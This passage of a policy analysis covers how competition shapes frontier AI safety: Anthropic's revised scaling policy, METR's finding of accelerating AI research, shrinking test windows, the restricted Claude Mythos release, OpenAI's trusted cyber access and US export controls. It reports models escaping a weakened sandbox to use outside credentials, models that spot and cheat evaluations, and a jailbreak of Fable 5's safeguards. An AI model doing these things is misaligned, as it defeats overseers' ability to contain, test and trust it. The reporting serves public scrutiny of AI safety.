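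OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* and announced stronger safeguards. The company had said in August that it would revise the framework, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not mention the clause about rivals.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, now also limits how far the company could use that clause. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. That commitment would still apply if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

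### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what its rivals did. The third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped this unconditional pledge.

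Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it thinks every developer of AI that can dramatically accelerate research should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with the model or with stolen weights. For its own AI at that level, Anthropic plans specific projects, such as security research and closer monitoring of its staff and systems, but does not guarantee that the result will be safe enough.

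Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had also come to think that fixed lists of required safeguards were too rigid for future models whose abilities it could not predict.

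Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they now depend on what it knows about its rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, which in AI research means models that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
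| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a rival is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards. The race models predict the most pressure to neglect safety in this situation.

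The second promise in the table resembles the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found could last, in which each firm holds back as long as the other does. But the firms in their model can see each other's progress, at least after a delay. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and it expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI has the same difficulty. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites its 2026 pause in training as the kind of decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. As long as companies keep most of their safety work confidential, promises to match each other will rarely take effect.

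Anthropic has stricter rules than OpenAI about citing rivals to justify going ahead. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic proceeds partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

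Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Critics also object that if the original pledge had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have said so in the policy. That objection is hard to answer, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is a large part of why it would.

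This is the most direct evidence of race pressure in any developer's published policy, because the company gives competition as its reason. But two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an existing threshold for automating AI research. Even a company with no rivals might want to loosen a pledge that was about to restrict it.

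Anthropic still delayed some of its work. In April it said explicitly that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though outsiders could no longer hold it to a rule. InfoCom reports that the company later delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

Other developers had made similar allowances earlier. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that already existed elsewhere counted for less. Both policies resemble OpenAI's use of a baseline more than Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead. Semafor reported that, around the time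 of Anthropic's change, Google DeepMind's chief executive suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

### When Anthropic reached its threshold

The new policy was soon tested. The threshold for AI research is meant to identify when AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Faster progress could bring every other danger sooner, before anyone has prepared for it.

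METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. From mid-August to late October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress only about doubled, which suggests either that they overestimated the benefit or that much of the work does not speed up with individual productivity.

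The figure of 1.9 applies mainly to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani say in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look higher.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, according to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From her reading of the new assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of dramatic acceleration seemed to have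 been crossed already.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

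Meeting the threshold did not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. The February text of its policy lists five things the company would do at this level:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats and misconduct, whether by people or by AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings
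- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them
- publish risk reports on all of this, which at least one independent expert body must review

Anthropic had already done some of this. It had launched the security projects by April, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on October 6, almost three months early. A company that promises only what it expects to achieve can prepare in advance and keep its promise more easily under pressure, but such a promise does not force it to make major sacrifices.

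The demanding obligation is the promise to delay when ahead, which applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. The promise therefore doesn't bind Anthropic if a rival is improving quickly or if the evidence is unclear. The original pledge depended only on the company's own models and safeguards.

Competition also limited what the public could learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give others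 "a roadmap" for going faster and so make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Safety and commercial interest are both reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which weighed more.

### Less time to test

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 described having six months before its release in 2023. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn note that other companies published their reports months after release or not at all.

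By July 2026 outside testers were making similar complaints about the wider industry. Some told Axios that they now had far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, so they could not run large evaluations in the time available.

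More frequent releases make this worse, because evaluators would have to divide their staff among more models even if every developer allowed as much testing time as before.

There is fairly good evidence that testing windows have shortened. Several testers described the change to Axios, and their accounts fit the earlier reports about OpenAI. But they gave no dates for particular models, and testers who had enough time had less reason to complain. A firm conclusion would require comparing the date each evaluator received each model with the model's release date, and developers do not consistently publish both dates.

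Evidence that competition caused the change is weaker. Axios describes American companies as racing to get models to market, which is a plausible explanation, but the testers' difficulties have several causes:

- **Faster development.** When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it explained that better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore relied more on automated tests that it could repeat for every model, with slower investigations by experts when its Safety Advisory Group asked for them.
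- **Cost.** Stronger models need harder tests, which use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a demanding test of hacking ability would require him to buy details of software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid for them too.
- **Models that recognise tests.** Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said models increasingly cheat and learn when someone is evaluating them. More time alone would not solve this.
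- **Dependence on the developer.** Companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as Chan put it. He thought the short windows and limited access both followed from this.

Competition could worsen the first and last of these. A company without competitors could improve its models just as often but wait before releasing them, and it would have less to lose by giving evaluators more time. But it might also see little reason to pay for outside scrutiny. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers could compare the time evaluators get when a rival is about to release a comparable model with the time they get when no rival is.

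Some recent arrangements, such as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, give evaluators much more time. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

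These assessments focus more on training and internal use than on the last days before a release, so they do not contradict the testers' complaints. They reflect the view of Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, that release is no longer the most important point for preventing harm, because a badly behaved model could already do damage during training or internal tests. A long study inside the company may catch such dangers better than a slightly longer test before launch.

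Rivalry can also raise safety standards, because one company's public pledge can put pressure on another. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising the same. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements fall short of that promise, though he considers the four groups credible and is glad that OpenAI has let them in.

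Developers sometimes choose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its framework required stronger safeguards, and it promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's hacking ability before release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Days later, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). It would be more useful to know how many people do this work and whether they can stop a release than whether the team keeps its name.

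## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model yet, and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. The company had given up its unconditional promise to pause two months earlier, yet it was now holding back a finished model while its competitors kept selling theirs.

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming made it very good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by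 connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The makers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview by having it attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

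Anthropic withheld the model because its skills could help attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first. It also expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to have equally capable models soon, and wanted defenders to fix the most widely used software before then.

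### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave those defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was therefore among the first outside companies to use the model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

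Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the chunks of text given to a model) and $125 per million output tokens (those it generates). The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, because volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone depends on.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

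### One model, two products

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a new model of the same class under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the earlier price.

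Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

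On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access. On June 9, it judged that its own safeguards were robust enough. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on June 2, but Anthropic also wanted to release Fable "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

In the race models, a developer gains speed by accepting more danger. Anthropic gained speed partly by blocking too many requests, which inconvenienced honest users. Whether it also accepted more danger depends on how well the classifiers resist attack. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying and failing to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on any request. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

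The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class that it could use for most purposes, although a US export-control order interrupted access on June 12. It still cannot get the model's unrestricted hacking ability. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and version 5.2 of both on November 9, keeping Mythos for vetted users each time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

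Access has nonetheless become much easier. In October Anthropic opened a three-level access programme that security teams can apply to join, and moved the Glasswing members into it. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

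The restricted model is also no longer far ahead of the others. In a test on 1,829 previously published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) notes that the two are roughly on par on Anthropic's other cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was withholding a model in April, but by November it was mostly withholding the version without filters, so the arrangement was closer to trusted access than to the original restricted release.

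Vetting users does not stop a model from overstepping its limits on its own. Anthropic tested for this by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and giving them tasks that mostly required escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models thus overstepped less often over five months of rapid releases, at least in tests. Help Net Security adds that the newest models suspected more often than earlier ones that they were being evaluated, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

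### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI announced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Glasswing and later expanded it to thousands of people and organisations. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI as saying it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI therefore aimed to admit as many defenders as it could verify, whereas Anthropic started with a list of partners.

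In late April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI at first trained this version mainly to be more permissive, without making it much more capable.

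OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw. The standard model declines, while a verified defender gets the exploit and a test server to try it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will use the exploit against a live machine.

In May OpenAI combined these levels with its programming agent, Codex, in an initiative called Daybreak. In June it released a stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber and let security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A company could then benefit from the model through its usual security vendor without passing OpenAI's vetting itself.

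OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Cyber in November. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and offered it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved Daybreak Red customers were to get access within weeks.

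Rivals caught up, and restriction spread, though in a milder form than Anthropic's first version. OpenAI did not get the idea of vetting users from Glasswing, and it never withheld GPT-5.5 itself from the public. In June, Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement, with a filtered model for everyone and an unfiltered one for vetted users. In October it let security teams apply for access by level, as OpenAI already did. Two companies are limited evidence of an industry norm, and the practice does not bind developers who publish their models' weights.

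*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader with a large advantage can be more cautious, and this case also fits that prediction. But Anthropic expanded access while its lead was shrinking and its safeguards were improving, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. The two companies competed to admit more defenders and to block less honest work, and neither responded to the other by selling unfiltered hacking ability to everyone. Such competition can serve users well, but it also gives both companies a reason to loosen their filters.

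### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the defenders' head start to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

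Repairs went much more slowly, especially in open-source software. Anthropic's public dashboard counts the open-source flaws the company has reported to maintainers. The May figures come from a message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
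| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, 61% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The software industry conventionally publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery.

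These figures probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and most of the reports went out without an independent check, so some were false alarms. But the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix exists, whether or not anyone has installed it. It also covers all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

Too few people are available to review and patch the flaws that Anthropic's models find. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a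 generally available model.

Commey's formula for the value of a head start shows how much the defender's speed matters. Assuming a head start of nine weeks, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and Commey's baseline for how soon attackers find a substitute, a defender who needs two weeks on average has about a 96% chance of finishing in time. The chance falls to 46% for a defender who needs three months on average, and to 15% for one who needs a year.

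Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that have been patched. The first batch of open-source reports looks more like the one-year case. The effective head start was longer than nine weeks if Fable's safeguards kept attackers from misusing it after June 9, and shorter if GPT-5.5 already gave them much of what they needed.

Finding and patching flaws is also only part of defence. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, told CyberScoop that the damage from a breach depends on how far an intruder can move before anyone notices, and no patching tool limits that.

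### Whether the danger justified the restriction

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and its public release caused no catastrophe. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found that the two models performed at a similar level, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the simulated attack on a company network.

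Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. AISI later found that the stronger version could also complete a second simulated attack, which no other model had done. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. It put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic made one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. AISI made the fourth, so the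 finding does not depend only on tests that Anthropic made or supported.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mosk's finding that companies with early access disclosed more flaws than Chinese firms without it has the same limitation, since the companies gained both a better model and the credits to run it.

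The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and the main gains were in ranking flaws by severity and raising fewer false alarms.

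Older models could already help defenders look for flaws, so most defenders lost less when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public than its announcement might suggest. The model's clearest advance was in writing exploits, which attackers need most. The evidence therefore supports a temporary restriction better than it supports the more dramatic descriptions of the model.

Other critics saw the restriction as marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of planting "seeds in the hype garden". Critics made similar complaints about GPT-2 in 2019. This time independent testers did examine the model, though Anthropic had to give them access. In its May update, Anthropic responded to doubts by citing AISI, the two exploit tests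 and the security company XBOW, which called Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own web test.

Those results are good evidence against the charge that Anthropic made up the model's ability. They cannot establish Anthropic's motives, because a justified restriction can still be excellent publicity. The credits also introduced some of the world's largest technology companies to a model they would later have to pay for.

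The most lasting objection is that Anthropic gave large companies an advantage over smaller defenders. Three of the launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and compete with firms that had no access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, a policy institute that considered the model a national security risk, describes the early programme as limited to "a few major technology companies".

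At first, Fable 5 did little to help everyone else. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of attack researchers at IBM, complained that it rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and that another security veteran set off its safeguards by asking for secure code. OpenAI has drawn similar complaints. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites security researchers who say the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers, who can strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

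Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others rely on, so that each repair protects people who never use the model. This defence is reasonable for shared software such as Linux or a web browser, but it does not cover the systems that a hospital or town council has built or configured for itself, which no Glasswing partner will inspect. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it offered the scanning tools it had built for Glasswing to trusted security teams on request. Since November, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the vetted programme. This option came seven months after the launch partners got access, and it requires an enterprise contract.

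## The US government's control of access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. That month the US government barred foreigners from two models Anthropic had just released, and asked OpenAI to limit one it was about to release. Both steps came within four weeks of an executive order under which government review of new models is voluntary. A government that made every developer wait could reduce the pressure to race, because nobody would lose customers to a rival by waiting. How much this would help depends largely on whether the government treats developers alike and whether they know the rules in advance.

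### Testing by agreement

The government already tested some models with their developers' consent through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. CAISI tests whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. On May 5, 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

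Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that Meta had still not signed by late June, when the White House was pressing it to join. The agreements let CAISI examine a model but not stop its release.

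### The June 2 executive order

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. According to Lawfare, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2.

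| | May draft | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Agencies in charge | Treasury, with support from several others | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency |
| Early access for others | Operators of critical infrastructure | Trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together |
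| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the review proposed in the draft would last at least 90 days, while Fortune (2026) reported that it would last up to 90. Either way, the signed order's shorter review is the largest known change. Lennett (2026) calls the two versions otherwise nearly identical in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Trump did not say which aspects he disliked, but his explanation makes it likely that competition with China helped to shorten the review. That competition therefore probably affected the government as well as the companies. Fortune also attributes the postponement to lobbying against the draft by technology executives, who had commercial reasons to warn about China. OpenAI, however, reportedly supported the draft.

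Under the signed order, the director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a classified test of a model's hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological threats would not qualify. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before its public release.

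The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had pushed to rule out licensing because he thought licences would protect the biggest laboratories from competition. But the clause only prevents agencies from using the order as authority to require a licence, and does not affect any powers they have under other laws.

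Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers who stay out of the voluntary scheme may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners for other companies' models. Agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme, and Anthropic and OpenAI both finished new models before then.

### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

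Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. After that, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model, transfer it within the country, or give any foreign national access to it. The requirement applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

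The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone that night and kept its older ones running. It could cut off access within hours only because it had kept the two models' weights private.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. Accounts differ on how serious the finding was. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. According to the risk analysts RANE (2026), the report made the White House worry about China getting access to the model. Anthropic says the technique made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

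Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim more easily. If Anthropic is right, blocking Fable 5 kept nothing in the Amazon report from China. Officials may have feared more broadly that someone who got past one filter would get past others and reach the much stronger abilities behind them. Anthropic considers that unlikely with this technique. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and it says the researchers got only some of those through.

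Before sending the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and it refused. Competition could explain the refusal, since Fable 5 was the company's new flagship and it was preparing to list its shares, but so could Anthropic's stated view that the danger was small. The informal request did not stop a developer whose promise to delay, made four months earlier, applied only under certain conditions. The official who spoke to Axios also said that the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that condition by improving Fable 5's safeguards.

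### Why the legal basis was new

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **The Export Control Reform Act of 2018**, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
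- **A rule on military intelligence**, which lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither had an obvious connection to chatbots. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Companies had relied for years on Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software remotely is not an export if neither the source code nor the underlying technology moves. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown, a law firm, reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

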